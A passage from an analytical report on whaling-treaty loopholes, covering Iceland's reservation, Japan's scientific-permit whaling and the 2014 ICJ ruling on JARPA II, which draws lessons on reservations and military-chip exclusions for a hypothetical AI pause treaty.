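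- It would never authorise commercial whaling without a sound scientific basis and an effective system of management and enforcement.

The promises probably made the reservation easier to accept, but Iceland kept the right to judge whether it had met them. No outside body had to agree that the talks had stalled or that the science was sound. The Commission did acknowledge in 2006 that the talks had reached an impasse, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling late that year. The promises also did not cover research. Iceland began killing minke whales under scientific permits in 2003, three years before the date it had given for commercial hunting.

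### Nineteen objections

Other governments could still object individually to the reservation, and nineteen did between November 2002 and June 2003. Sweden objected first, six weeks after voting for Iceland's membership. Finland, which Down To Earth's *On thin ice* also lists among Iceland's supporters in Cambridge, objected the following May.

The nineteen countries disagreed about what their objections meant. Italy, Mexico and New Zealand refused to treat Iceland as a party to the treaty. Sweden held that Iceland was a party and was fully bound by the ban. Six others, including Germany, Australia and the United States, accepted that the treaty, or at least everything in it except the ban, could apply between them and Iceland. The remaining nine, including Britain and France, did not address the question.

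None of this had much practical effect. Iceland took its seat, voted, and eventually went whaling. Italy, Mexico and New Zealand have sat with Iceland in the Commission, although they do not consider it a member.

### Was the reservation valid?

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules on reservations (FCDO, 1980). It does not apply directly to the 1946 whaling treaty, but Davies notes that its rules on reservations arguably reflect customary law, which binds states anyway. Iceland also relied on these rules.

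According to the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), a state makes a reservation when it signs, ratifies or joins a treaty. Iceland had missed its chance to object to the ban while it was a member, but because it had left, it could attach a reservation to its application to rejoin.

Article 19 of the Vienna Convention permits a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty allows only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is "incompatible with the object and purpose of the treaty". The Whaling Convention has no clause on reservations, so the dispute was over whether Iceland's reservation was compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Germany and the Netherlands called the ban a fundamental aspect of how the Commission manages whaling. Spain, Portugal, Australia and New Zealand said outright that the reservation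 was incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

Norway's exemption from the Moratorium under Article V seriously weakens that argument. If that exemption is compatible with the treaty's purpose, it is hard to see why the same exemption for Iceland would not be. The preamble's reference to developing the whaling industry also suggests that the two are compatible.

Portugal's argument about timing was better. Iceland was a member in 1982 and could have objected within the 90 days, as Norway did. If a member can miss the deadline, leave and return with a reservation, the deadline means little. A state that had never been a member would have a stronger claim, since it had no earlier chance to object. Greenpeace, in Scoop's *Iceland's membership of International Whaling Commission*, asked what would stop other countries from doing the same. Iceland's is still the only reservation against the Moratorium,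 although several members have attached statements to their membership, mostly about disputed territory or coastal waters.

Another question was who should decide whether to accept the reservation. Under Article 20 of the Vienna Convention, a reservation to the founding treaty of an international organisation needs the acceptance of that organisation's "competent organ". The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, explains that each state can accept or reject a reservation to an ordinary treaty for itself, but an organisation could not work if some members regarded a state as a fellow member and others did not. According to the International Law Commission's guideline, the competent organ is the one that admits members, amends the founding treaty or interprets it. The whaling Commission does not vote on ordinary applications to join, but it does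 amend the Schedule, which is part of the treaty. It therefore looks like the right body, although the guideline dates from well after the dispute.

Both sides changed their position on the Commission's authority when it suited them. In May 2002 Norway questioned whether the Commission had the power to accept or reject Iceland, according to Scoop's *Statement by Iceland*. By March 2003 Norway argued that the Cambridge decision bound every member and that the individual objections had no legal effect. The reservation's opponents had won a vote in 2001 establishing that the Commission could decide, but they lodged their own objections after its decision went against them.

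It is unclear whether the Commission accepted the reservation in Cambridge. If Davies is right about the deciding motion, members voted on whether an earlier ruling bound the chairman. The head of the Swedish Foreign Ministry's legal department said the vote made Iceland a member but did not mean that Sweden had agreed to Icelandic whaling. But the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002) notes that Iceland had described the reservation as an integral part of its application, which makes it difficult to accept the application without accepting the reservation.

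No court has ruled on any of this, and the effect of finding the reservation invalid would have been uncertain. The International Law Commission holds that one state's acceptance cannot make an impermissible reservation permissible, but that leaves open whether Iceland would be a full member without its reservation or not a member at all. The latter seems more natural, since Iceland had agreed to join only with the reservation. The Whaling Convention would then not have restricted its hunt. Only Sweden's reading would have stopped the whaling, and Iceland rejected that reading in June 2003, citing Article 21 of the Vienna Convention. Under that article, a state that objects to a reservation but keeps the treaty in force loses the benefit of the disputed provision "to the extent of the reservation".

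On balance, Iceland argued more convincingly about the treaty's purpose, and its opponents about the deadline. The uncertainty helped Iceland because it could keep whaling while the dispute was unsettled.

### Iceland's whaling since 2006

Iceland hunts fin whales, the second-largest animals on earth, and minke whales. According to Davies, it killed 142 fin whales and 59 minke whales commercially in 2010, all in its own waters. Fin whale hunting has been intermittent, partly because it depends on sales to Japan. Exporting the meat required another opt-out, a reservation to the treaty on trade in endangered species that Iceland had entered in 2000. Iceland continued whaling after the United States, the EU's then 28 members and others formally protested against both the hunt and the trade, as the Animal Welfare Institute's *Thirty-Five Governments Call on Iceland to Stop Whaling* reports.

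Iceland's whalers killed 24 fin whales in 2023 and none in 2024 or 2025. The Dutch treaty record, updated since Türkiye joined on 30 December 2025, still lists Iceland as a party with its reservation. Like Russia with its objection, Iceland gives up nothing by keeping the reservation, whether or not anyone is hunting.

### Reservations in an AI pause

If an AI pause treaty had no clause on reservations, the same Vienna Convention rules would apply. A state that tried to exclude its own large training runs would have a weaker case than Iceland had. The MIRI draft's single primary purpose leaves little room for such an exclusion, and the draft has no objection procedure to suggest that its drafters would accept one. But the treaty's members would still have to argue about its purpose, perhaps for years, while the state went on training.

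It would at least be clearer than it was in Iceland's case who decides whether to accept a reservation. The Executive Council would probably decide, and the United States and China could each veto a reservation there, so an applicant could not get in by one vote as Iceland did. The veto would restrain the two founders less. If either made its own ratification conditional on a reservation, the other would have to accept it or lose the agreement.

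Drafters can avoid most of this by forbidding reservations. The Council of Europe did so in its 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with a single exception for federal states whose central governments lack power over some of the matters it covers. Yet the convention leaves national defence outside its scope and does not require members to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Governments that wanted military AI left out did not need a reservation, because the treaty already excluded it for everyone. It is therefore hard to judge how strict a treaty is from a ban on reservations without also checking its scope.

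An AI pause would not work if it exempted defence in this way, because a large training run is as dangerous in a military data centre as in a commercial one. Suppose a state owns a million H100-equivalents. It offers to place 900,000 of them under monitoring, but only if the members exempt training runs on the 100,000 that its armed forces use. The members could refuse, accept, or offer to exempt only 1,000 chips. The table shows how quickly the unmonitored chips could complete a training run if the state linked them all and ran them at half their top speed.

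| Outcome | Unmonitored chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state stays outside | 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| It joins with its military chips excluded | 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| It joins with 1,000 chips excluded | 1,000 | 23 days | 6.3 years |

By accepting the original offer, members would bring 90% of the state's chips under inspection. A 90% cut in a whale catch would give members most of what they wanted, because far more whales would survive. But the danger from AI depends more on the largest training run than on total computing, and the excluded chips could complete a run at a hundred times the Strict Threshold in just over three weeks. The armed forces could then copy the resulting model to any civilian data centre in the country.

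An inspector who learned of a huge run at a military site could no longer report it as a breach. The other governments would want the same exclusion, starting with the two that have the most advanced AI. Reciprocity would not protect the other members, because under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention, a reservation releases them from the provision only in their dealings with the state that made it. They would still have to observe the limit toward each other, so they could not lawfully match that state's military runs.

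Refusing to admit the state with the exclusion would do less harm than the table suggests. Scher and colleagues want to control exports of AI chips, offer members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and apply sanctions where incentives fail. A state outside the agreement would find it harder to replace or add to its million chips. Admitting it with the exclusion would remove much of that pressure, and might supply it with new chips while its military programme continued. Still, a state with that many chips and a domestic chip industry might hold out for a long time, and members might then prefer a bad agreement with it to no agreement.

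The counter-offer is better, though not safe. A thousand chips could reach the Strict Threshold in 23 days and about sixteen times the threshold in a year. Inspectors would also have to confirm the number of chips on a military site, even if they never saw what the chips were doing. Members could add two safeguards that Iceland's reservation lacked: an expiry date, so that the exclusion would end unless the Executive Council renewed it, and a rule letting the Technical Body judge whether the state had kept its promises.

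A ban on reservations would also prevent a state from leaving and then rejoining with a reservation, as Iceland did. If negotiators could not agree to ban all reservations, they could still bind a returning state to every limit that applied to it when it left and any that members have adopted since.

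## How whaling continued under scientific permits

Article VIII of the Whaling Convention lets a government give its nationals special permits to kill whales for research. A government needs neither an objection nor a reservation to issue one, and it can let the researchers sell the meat. This article allowed Iceland to hunt minke whales in 2003, while it was still promising not to whale commercially. Japan's whalers killed whales under special permits every year from 1987 until Japan left the treaty in 2019.

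### What Article VIII allows

The clause comes from a 1937 agreement that let governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The drafters of the 1946 treaty reused the phrase. At the time, commercial whalers could hunt under the ordinary quotas, so a permit was presumably useful mainly to a scientist who needed an animal that the rules protected.

The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic*, its 2014 judgment on one of Japan's programmes, reproduces the main provisions:

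- Any member government may grant a permit to any of its nationals. Neither the Commission nor another government has to agree.
- The government sets the number of whales, and any other conditions, as it "thinks fit". The article gives no maximum.
- Whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the rest of the treaty. A zero catch limit does not apply to it, nor does a sanctuary.
- The government must report each permit to the Commission at once. It may revoke a permit at any time, but the article sets no expiry date.
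- Whalers must process the carcasses "so far as practicable", and the government decides what happens to the proceeds.

The article does not define scientific research.

The rule on carcasses allowed meat from research to end up in shops. An adult Antarctic minke whale weighs eight to ten tonnes, but Japan's researchers mostly wanted its stomach contents, blubber measurements and ear plugs, which show its age. In 1946 throwing the rest of a whale overboard would have seemed wasteful, so the drafters told governments to have it processed. They did not say who could buy the products or how much a programme could earn. Australia, Japan and New Zealand disagreed about nearly everything else in the court case, but all three accepted that the article permits sales, though New Zealand added that it does not require them.

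A larger sample normally costs more, which gives researchers a reason to stop at the number a study needs. That reason is weaker when they can sell the whales, because the sales help cover the added cost.

The Moratorium made the exemption much more valuable, because a permit became the only lawful way for a member bound by the ban to catch whales to sell. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* reports that Japan killed 840 whales under special permits in the 31 years before the ban, or about 27 a year. From 1987 to 2019, Japan averaged about 550 a year, about twenty times as many.

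### The programmes and their catches

The figures below add up the yearly entries in *Total catches since 1986*, which include whales that the crews shot and lost.

| Programme | Seasons | Whales killed | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Antarctic (JARPA) | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 6,816 | Minke |
| Japan, Antarctic (JARPA II) | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | 3,912 | 3,894 minke, 18 fin |
| Japan, Antarctic (NEWREP-A) | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 1,337 | Minke |
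| Japan, North Pacific | 1994 to 2018 | 5,494 | 3,076 minke, 1,628 sei, 734 Bryde's, 56 sperm |
| Iceland | 1986 to 1989 | 362 | 292 fin, 70 sei |
| Iceland | 2003 to 2007 | 200 | Minke |
| Norway | 1988 to 1994 | 289 | Minke |
| South Korea | 1986 | 69 | Minke |

Japan accounts for 95% of the total. Its first programme, the Japanese Whale Research Program under Special Permit in the Antarctic (JARPA), began in the season after its commercial whaling there ended. In 1987, Japan presented the Commission with a plan to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. The Commission adopted a British resolution recommending that Japan issue no permit until it had resolved the uncertainties in the plan. Japan then dropped the sperm whales, reduced the minke sample to 300 and called the first season a feasibility study.

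*The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States* (Sumi 1989) reports that scientists met in Cambridge from 15 to 17 December to examine Japan's revised plan and could not agree on it. The research ship left Japan on 23 December. The Commission's members voted by post, 19 to 6 with two abstentions, to ask Japan to stop. The Commission announced the result on 15 February, almost eight weeks after the ship sailed. Japan went ahead with the hunt and killed 273 whales.

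JARPA had four stated aims, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research's *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017). They were to estimate biological figures for managing minke whales, such as how many die of natural causes each year, to work out how the whales divide into separate stocks, to study their role in the Antarctic ecosystem, and to study how environmental change affects them. Japan told the court that it could manage with 300 whales a year instead of 825 because it had lengthened the programme. It raised the figure to 400, plus or minus 10%, from the 1995/96 season.

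The institute that ran JARPA was a nonprofit founded in October 1987, a month before Japan's last commercial whaling company dissolved. It held the permits and received government subsidies, while a for-profit company, Kyodo Senpaku, caught the whales and sold the meat on its behalf. Sumi, a Japanese professor of international law who defended the programme, stresses that any profit had to go back into research. That answers the charge that somebody was getting rich, but it also means the research depended partly on the sales. A 2007 paper that Japan submitted to the Scientific Committee described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover some of the cost.

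JARPA II followed in November 2005. Its annual targets were 850 minke whales, again plus or minus 10%, and, after a two-year trial, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The Japanese government, acting alone, had raised the upper limit for minke whales from 440 to 935 in a single year. The programme aimed to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track the boundaries between stocks and improve the management of minke whales. It ran in six-year phases and had no end date.

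The catches fell well short of those targets. Japan took no humpbacks, because the Commission's chair had asked it not to. It took 18 fin whales in nine seasons, partly because its main ship could not haul such large animals on board. The minke catch fell from 856 in the first season to 103 in 2012/13. Japan blamed a fire aboard the ship and harassment by Sea Shepherd, an activist group, while Australia blamed falling demand for whale meat. Harassment cannot be the whole explanation because, as the International Court of Justice pointed out, the catch had already dropped to between 500 and 560 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described.

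After the court ruled against JARPA II in March 2014, Japan did not hunt whales in the Antarctic for a season. It then returned with a new program, NEWREP-A, and killed between 333 and 335 minke whales each year. Japan's permit whaling ended when it withdrew from the treaty in 2019, according to *International Whaling Commission*, a page from the US agency NOAA Fisheries.

The North Pacific programmes drew less attention but expanded further. They began in 1994 with 21 minke whales. Japan added Bryde's and sperm whales in 2000, then sei whales and a coastal minke hunt in 2002. The sei whale hunt also fell under the treaty on trade in endangered species (CITES), which bars bringing sei whales in from the high seas for mainly commercial purposes. The Animal Welfare Institute's *Legality of Japan's Issuance of Introduction from the Sea (IFS) Certificates*, a campaign group's legal brief, argues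 that Japan broke this rule by certifying packaged sei whale meat as a scientific import. The whaling treaty allowed the meat to be sold, so the sale could be challenged only under a different agreement.

The smaller programmes also tended to start when commercial whaling stopped. Iceland and South Korea issued permits in 1986, the first year of the ban, and Norway did so in 1988, the year after its last commercial catch of the decade. Iceland killed about 90 whales a year until 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). The Commission had recommended by consensus in 1986 that such products go mainly to local consumers, but the recommendation was not binding. South Korea stopped after one season. It announced in 2012 that it would start again but never submitted a proposal, according to Rockwell's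 *2013 International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013).

### A committee that could comment but not refuse

Since 1979 governments have had to show a proposed permit to the Commission's Scientific Committee before issuing it. Paragraph 30 of the Schedule, reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission, requires them to do this early enough for the committee to review and comment. The proposal must state the research aims and the number, sex, size and stock of the whales. It must also cover the likely effect on the stock and the opportunities for foreign scientists to take part.

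The committee can't block a permit, however critical its comments are. Most of its members are scientists nominated by member governments, so the applicant country's nominees can defend its proposal within the committee. When members disagree, the committee generally reports the different views without adopting the majority's. In 1997, for instance, its mid-term review of JARPA included a one-page summary of opposing opinions on whether scientists needed to kill whales to study how they divide into separate stocks.

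The case of JARPA II shows how little scientific review could achieve. The Commission asked Japan in 2003 not to start another Antarctic programme until the committee had finished an in-depth review of JARPA. Japan submitted its plan for JARPA II in March 2005 anyway. Sixty-three participants in the committee refused to join the review of JARPA II because they thought nobody could judge a second programme before assessing the first. They sent separate comments criticising the new programme's aims and methods. The hunt began in November 2005, and the committee held its final review of JARPA in December 2006, during the fleet's second season under the new plan.

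Japan later argued in court that the committee had never expressed "any specific concern about the JARPA II sample size". A committee that does not adopt majority views will seldom express a concern as a body, even if most of its members share it, so its silence looks like approval to outsiders.

Australia and Japan disagree about what the final review of JARPA concluded. Australia said the committee could not say that JARPA had met any of its aims, including estimating natural deaths precisely enough. Japan replied that the review led to further analysis, and that in 2010 the committee accepted an estimate based on JARPA's data. Both accounts could be true, in which case the programme took 18 years of whaling and five more of analysis to produce one of its main results.

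The full Commission was more openly critical than its scientists. According to one of its own resolutions, it had passed more than 30 resolutions on special permits since the ban began. In them, it asked governments to take account of the committee's comments, to keep lethal research out of sanctuaries and, in 2003, to end it altogether. These resolutions were not binding, and the Commission could not solve the problem by amending the Schedule, because Article VIII is in the convention's main text and exempts permit whaling from the Schedule's catch limits.

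In 2016 the Commission tried again with a resolution on improving its review of scientific permits. The resolution could not take the power to issue permits away from governments, although The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* reported that a standing committee would issue them in future, with the applicant present only as an observer. Nicolas Entrup, a consultant for the Swiss group OceanCare, told the same outlet that the Commission "doesn't have any teeth". Japan's government went on issuing its own permits, and its Antarctic fleet killed 335 whales the following season.

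### Was it research?

Japan had a serious scientific case for whaling under permits. The Commission was due to review the Moratorium by 1990, and Japan understood the ban to rest on a lack of data about whale stocks, so collecting data was the obvious way to get it lifted. But the ban had also cut off the main source of data, because scientists had taken most of their samples from commercial catches. The Scientific Committee had warned in 1972 that it could not obtain some kinds of information it needed without those catches. Sumi suspected that governments opposed to whaling were content to leave the gaps in the data, because uncertainty helped keep the ban in place.

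The hunt was also small relative to the stock. Sumi quotes the British fisheries scientist J. A. Gulland, who estimated that the original plan would have killed around 0.1% of Antarctic minke whales each year. Australia did not claim in court that JARPA II would harm the stocks, even with its larger targets. The switch to permits also reduced the hunt. Japan's fleet had taken 1,941 minke whales in its last commercial Antarctic season, seven times as many as in JARPA's first season.

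Critics replied that managing whales did not require most of the data Japan was collecting. The Revised Management Procedure, which the Commission accepted in 1994, needs little beyond catch records and a count of whales, which surveyors can make from a ship. Japan disputed this, saying that putting the procedure into practice takes a huge amount of data at each step. But Sumi's own article weakens Japan's position. He describes international survey cruises before JARPA, for which Japan lent ships free of charge, and calls the research Japan had paid for over those nine years the only source of information on the state of Antarctic whales.

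The critics could also quote Japanese officials. One said in 1983 that the aim was to ensure that whaling could "continue in some form or another". The next year, a government study group recommended scientific whaling as a way to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat". Japan said that Australia had taken the statements from the 1980s out of context. It also argued that a state may do research in the hope of resuming commercial whaling. That seems right, because a company that tests a drug to sell it is still doing research. The remark about the meat supply is harder to explain, because a stable supply has no bearing on how many whales a study needs.

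Japan's legal argument relied on the wording of Article VIII. Under that article, only the whalers' own government may issue a permit, that government sets the number of whales, and the text provides for the proceeds of sales. Australia and New Zealand relied on the treaty's purpose and argued that a government could not use an exception to defeat the system the exception was part of. *Separate opinion of Judge Xue* observes that each party "underscores one side of the Convention". The text strongly supports Japan on numbers and sales. It gives less support to Japan's further claim that a government has wide discretion to decide whether its own programme counts as research, the claim the court examined most closely.

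### Subsistence whaling, an exemption the Commission controls

The same treaty system has another exemption, but governments cannot license hunts under it by themselves. Paragraph 13 of the Schedule allows indigenous communities to hunt whales for their own needs. According to the NOAA Fisheries page, the communities that use it live in Greenland, Russia, the United States, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. Their governments bring evidence of the communities' cultural and nutritional needs to the Commission. After the Scientific Committee calculates how many whales the hunters can safely strike, the Commission sets the limits by the usual three-quarters majority.

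The International Whaling Commission allowed Alaskan and Russian hunters to land a combined 392 bowhead whales from 2019 to 2025. It also limited the number struck to 67 a year, because some whales escape or sink after being hit. Hunters may use strikes left over from earlier years, but these can raise a year's limit by no more than half. The Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule* requires the meat to be used only for local consumption.

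| | Special permit | Subsistence limit for bowheads |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The whalers' own government | The Commission |
| Who sets the number | The same government | The Commission, on scientific advice |
| What the applicant must show | A research plan, for comment only | Need, and a hunt the stock can bear |
| Who may have the meat | Anyone the government allows | Local people |
| When it expires | When the government decides | After a fixed block of years |

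The Commission allowed 280 bowhead landings for 2003 to 2007, 392 for 2019 to 2025 and, according to PolicyRisk's *Eskimo Whalers Get 93 Bowhead Quota*, 336 for 2026 to 2031, an average of 56 a year in each period. Hunters who want a higher limit must persuade other governments, whereas Japan doubled its own Antarctic target without needing their agreement.

The Commission's control can harm people who have little influence over it. In May 2002, renewal of the bowhead limit failed by one vote to reach the required three-quarters, with 32 votes for, 11 against and two abstentions. Some opponents doubted the science, but they also said that Japan should get a subsistence quota for four coastal whaling villages, as the International Whaling Commission recorded. The Alaskan hunt had become a bargaining chip in an argument about Japan. According to Alaska Public Media's *Reactions from Utqiagvik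 on a whaling quota rule change* (2018), the hunters spent several months thinking they might have to stop or break the law. A special meeting in Cambridge approved the limit by consensus that October.

Hunting can also continue after the Commission refuses a quota. In 2012 it voted down a larger quota for Greenland, which left Greenland without agreed limits. Greenland then set its own quotas, and its hunters killed 198 whales under them in 2013.

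In 2018 the Commission adopted a "limited automatic renewal" by 58 votes to seven, with five abstentions, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. When a block of years ends, the catch limits now continue for another six years if certain conditions hold, including that the science still shows a healthy stock. A hostile minority can no longer end a hunt just by withholding its votes, but a community that wants a larger quota still has to ask for one. The first renewal passed in September 2024 "without rancor or debate", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

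Japan never obtained the subsistence quota for its coastal villages. But in 2002, the year its supporters blocked the Alaskan hunt over that quota, Japan began issuing scientific permits to hunt minke whales off its coast. Its whalers had killed about 1,500 whales in that coastal hunt by the end of 2018. Japan may have had scientific reasons for starting it. Still, the Commission's strict control of the subsistence exemption did little to limit coastal whaling as long as a government could approve its own hunt under the scientific exemption.

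## What the 2014 court ruling counted as research

The Commission could criticise Japan's permits but could not cancel them. In May 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague that settles disputes between states. The Court can hear such a case only if both states have accepted its authority, which Australia had done through a general declaration in 2002 and Japan through one in 2007. Japan argued that a reservation about disputed sea areas in Australia's declaration ruled this case out, but the judges unanimously disagreed. New Zealand intervened and largely supported Australia's reading of Article VIII.

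The Court gave its judgment on 31 March 2014, nine years after Japan submitted its plan for JARPA II, its second Antarctic programme, and more than eight years after the hunt began. The case covered only JARPA II, so the judges did not rule on the first Antarctic programme, JARPA, or on the hunts in the North Pacific.

### The two-step test

The International Court of Justice divided Article VIII's phrase "for purposes of scientific research" into two requirements. The programme must involve scientific research, and the killing must be for the purposes of that research. The judges assessed the second requirement by asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

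Australia wanted a demanding definition of scientific research, and its expert Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist, proposed four criteria. Research should have defined and achievable aims that matter for managing whale stocks, kill whales only if no other method will work, go through peer review, and avoid harming the stocks. The Court thought these criteria described one expert's view of good research, and did not find them in the treaty. It offered no definition of its own. JARPA II passed the first step easily, because its scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data on subjects that the Commission's guidelines recognised.

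The second step was much harder for Japan. Japan first argued that the judges could ask only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith, but near the end of the hearings it accepted that the decision had to be "objectively reasonable". The Court held that the purpose of a hunt "cannot depend simply on that State's perception" and expected Japan to explain its choices. The Court would not judge whether the aims were scientifically important, or whether Japan had found the best way to pursue them.

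The Court also declined to rule on Japan's motives. Australia had quoted Japanese officials to show that the science was a cover for commercial whaling. The judges said that governments often have several goals at once, and that a programme can still be research even if an official wants whaling to continue. But that wish cannot justify killing more whales. "The research objectives alone must be sufficient" to justify the programme, the Court wrote. For the same reason, a government may sell the meat, but it may not fund the research by killing more whales than the research reasonably needs.

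Under this approach, the judges did not have to decide whether Japan had acted in bad faith. They also did not need to decide whether JARPA II was commercial whaling, because they read the Moratorium as covering all whaling outside the scientific and subsistence exemptions. Under a narrower reading, a hunt that was neither proper research nor clearly commercial would have escaped regulation.

### Killing whales, and killing twice as many

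Both sides agreed that scientists cannot examine a living whale's stomach contents or internal organs, so the Court accepted that some killing could be reasonable. It then looked for evidence that Japan had considered killing fewer whales and relying more on other methods, such as taking small skin samples or attaching satellite tags. The Commission's guidelines asked governments to consider this, and Japan's own claim that it killed no more whales than necessary implied that somebody had checked.

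During the hearings, a judge asked Japan what analysis it had done. Japan cited two documents. One was the Scientific Committee's one-page summary of opposing opinions from 1997, eight years before JARPA II. The other was a 2007 paper that discussed the needs of the earlier programme, although JARPA II was already running by then. The Court found no evidence that Japan had ever studied whether other methods could reduce the catch.

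Japan said that JARPA II had more ambitious aims than JARPA, above all in modelling how minke, fin and humpback whales compete for food, and so needed a doubled target of 850 minkes a year, along with 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The judges compared the two research plans and found that their aims overlapped considerably. Japan itself had described the research items and methods as "basically the same".

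Japan said it had not waited for the final review of JARPA because a pause would have interrupted its data series. The Court thought this explanation weakened Japan's case, since continuity matters most when the new research resembles the old. Japan could have preserved continuity by staying at JARPA's maximum of 440 minke whales until the review was finished, but its fleet took 853 in the new program's first season.

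### How Japan arrived at 850

Japan's researchers first listed what they wanted to measure in minke whales, including the age at which they mature, the share of females that are pregnant and the thickness of their blubber. For each item, they calculated how many whales they would need to detect a change. They then chose an overall sample size that would be large enough for most of the items.

The dispute was over the inputs they chose, not the formula they used, because small changes in the inputs make a very large difference to the number of whales. The table gives some of the results for the pregnancy rate, assuming that 90% of mature females are pregnant at the start.

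| Yearly fall in the pregnancy rate that the study should detect | Whales needed each year, six-year study | Whales needed each year, twelve-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

A longer study needs fewer whales a year because a steady trend changes the rate more by the end, making it easier to distinguish from chance variation. To detect a yearly fall of 1.5%, researchers would need to kill 3,978 whales over six years but only 1,044 over twelve. Japan's researchers chose the six-year period and a yearly fall of between 1% and 1.5%, so they recommended killing between 663 and 1,617 whales a year for this item. For most other items, they arrived at figures between 800 and 1,000.

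Japan's research plan explained the choice of inputs to its sample-size calculations for only one item, the age at sexual maturity. In court, Japan first said that it had used a six-year period to match the programme's own review cycle. It then withdrew that explanation and said the period matched the review cycle of the Commission's procedure for setting catch limits. Its own expert, Lars Walløe, called the period "arbitrary". He thought the minke sample was about the right size, but had the impression that funding had influenced the numbers, and he did not mind that. Australia's expert, Marc Mangel, testified that a smaller catch would give nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute him.

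For fin whales and humpbacks, the researchers chose a twelve-year period because a six-year study would have needed large samples. They calculated that they still needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect the change they were looking for in the age at maturity, but they set the target at 50. The fin whale sample also could not be random, because most of the fin whales lived north of the research area and Japan's ships could handle only the smaller ones. Walløe described this part of the plan as "not very well conceived".

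These flaws also undermined the case for killing 850 minke whales. Japan had said it needed that many to model competition among all three species. If the data on two of them would be too sparse to use, and would arrive six years later than the data on the third, the model was hardly a reason to double the minke sample.

Australia argued that Japan had first settled on about 850 whales and then picked inputs that would produce that number. The Court did not adopt this as a finding, but said the missing explanations lent support to it.

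### Low catches and few results

Japan told the Court that its low catches, which averaged about 450 minke whales a year, could still give useful results if the research ran for longer or accepted less accuracy. This is statistically true. By the researchers' own figures, 450 whales a year for six years would be enough to detect a 2% yearly fall in the pregnancy rate, but not a 1.5% fall. But if the smaller catch was enough, Japan needed to explain why it had asked for 850, and it never did. It also never revised its aims or targets to fit the catches, and it went on issuing permits for 50 humpbacks a year after suspending plans to kill any.

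Japan added that it could study the two larger species without killing them and use the results in its ecosystem model. The judges took this as a sign that the model did not strictly require killing.

The Court gave less space to three other factors. JARPA II had no end date, although the Commission's guidelines called for a time frame with intermediate targets. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could name only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, which used data from a total of nine whales and did not address the programme's aims. The judges accepted that the main results would come later, but the first six-year phase had already ended in 2011. Japan's evidence of cooperation with other scientists concerned JARPA, not JARPA II. Walløe said that working with foreign programmes would be difficult "for personal and political reasons", since many scientists object to killing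 whales.

The judges weighed all of this together and did not say which failings would have been enough by themselves. The unexplained sample sizes seem to have counted most, because the Court returned to them at nearly every stage of its reasoning. A government planning a new programme could learn from the judgment what it would have to explain, but not how good the explanation had to be.

### Twelve votes to four

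The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits fell outside Article VIII. Japan had therefore broken the Moratorium in every year it issued them. Its catch of fin whales also broke a ban on factory ships and the closure of the Southern Ocean to commercial whaling. Its minke catch broke neither rule, because the factory ship ban exempts minke whales and Japan had objected to the closure as it applied to them. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under the programme.

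The judges also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit its plan to the Scientific Committee for review before issuing permits, even though the programme did not qualify as research under the treaty.

The four dissenting judges were Hisashi Owada, Ronny Abraham, Mohamed Bennouna and Abdulqawi Yusuf. Owada (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, argued that the treaty leaves the design of research to the government that issues the permit, and scientific criticism of it to the Scientific Committee. He pointed out that the 1946 conference had not adopted a delegate's proposal to make governments consult the Commission before issuing permits. Because international law presumes that states act in good faith, he thought Australia should have had to prove that the programme was unreasonable. In his view, defects in a research programme did not turn it into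 commercial whaling.

Abraham (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham*, doubted that the Court had really set Japan's motives aside. Japan had presented JARPA II as science, used scientific methods and published results. He argued that ruling that such a programme was not for research implicitly questioned Japan's good faith, and that the evidence was too weak to justify doing so.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) calls it paradoxical that a programme could be scientific research but not be for the purposes of research. The paradox is less serious than it looks. If a study needs 100 whales and its organisers kill 800, they are doing research, but the research does not explain most of the killing.

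Yusuf's other objection is probably the strongest in the dissents. The Court found the samples larger than was reasonable but never said what number would have been reasonable or how to work one out. He thought scientists could reasonably disagree about this and that judges were in no position to settle it.

The majority would answer that it had asked Japan for its reasons, and that Japan could have defended the figure of 850 if those reasons were good. Owada himself favoured a test of whether a government's decision is based on "coherent reasoning" and respectable scientific opinion. Japan would have struggled to pass even that test, because it changed its explanation for the six-year period during the hearings and its own expert conceded that the researchers had not always been clear about their sample sizes.

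The objection about the burden of proof is harder to dismiss. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, defended the outcome but accepted that the Court could be criticised for not expressly explaining why it had shifted the burden to Japan. There was a practical reason to shift it, because only Japan knew how its researchers had chosen their inputs. If Australia had carried the whole burden, Japan could have gained by explaining as little as possible.

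### The redesigned programme

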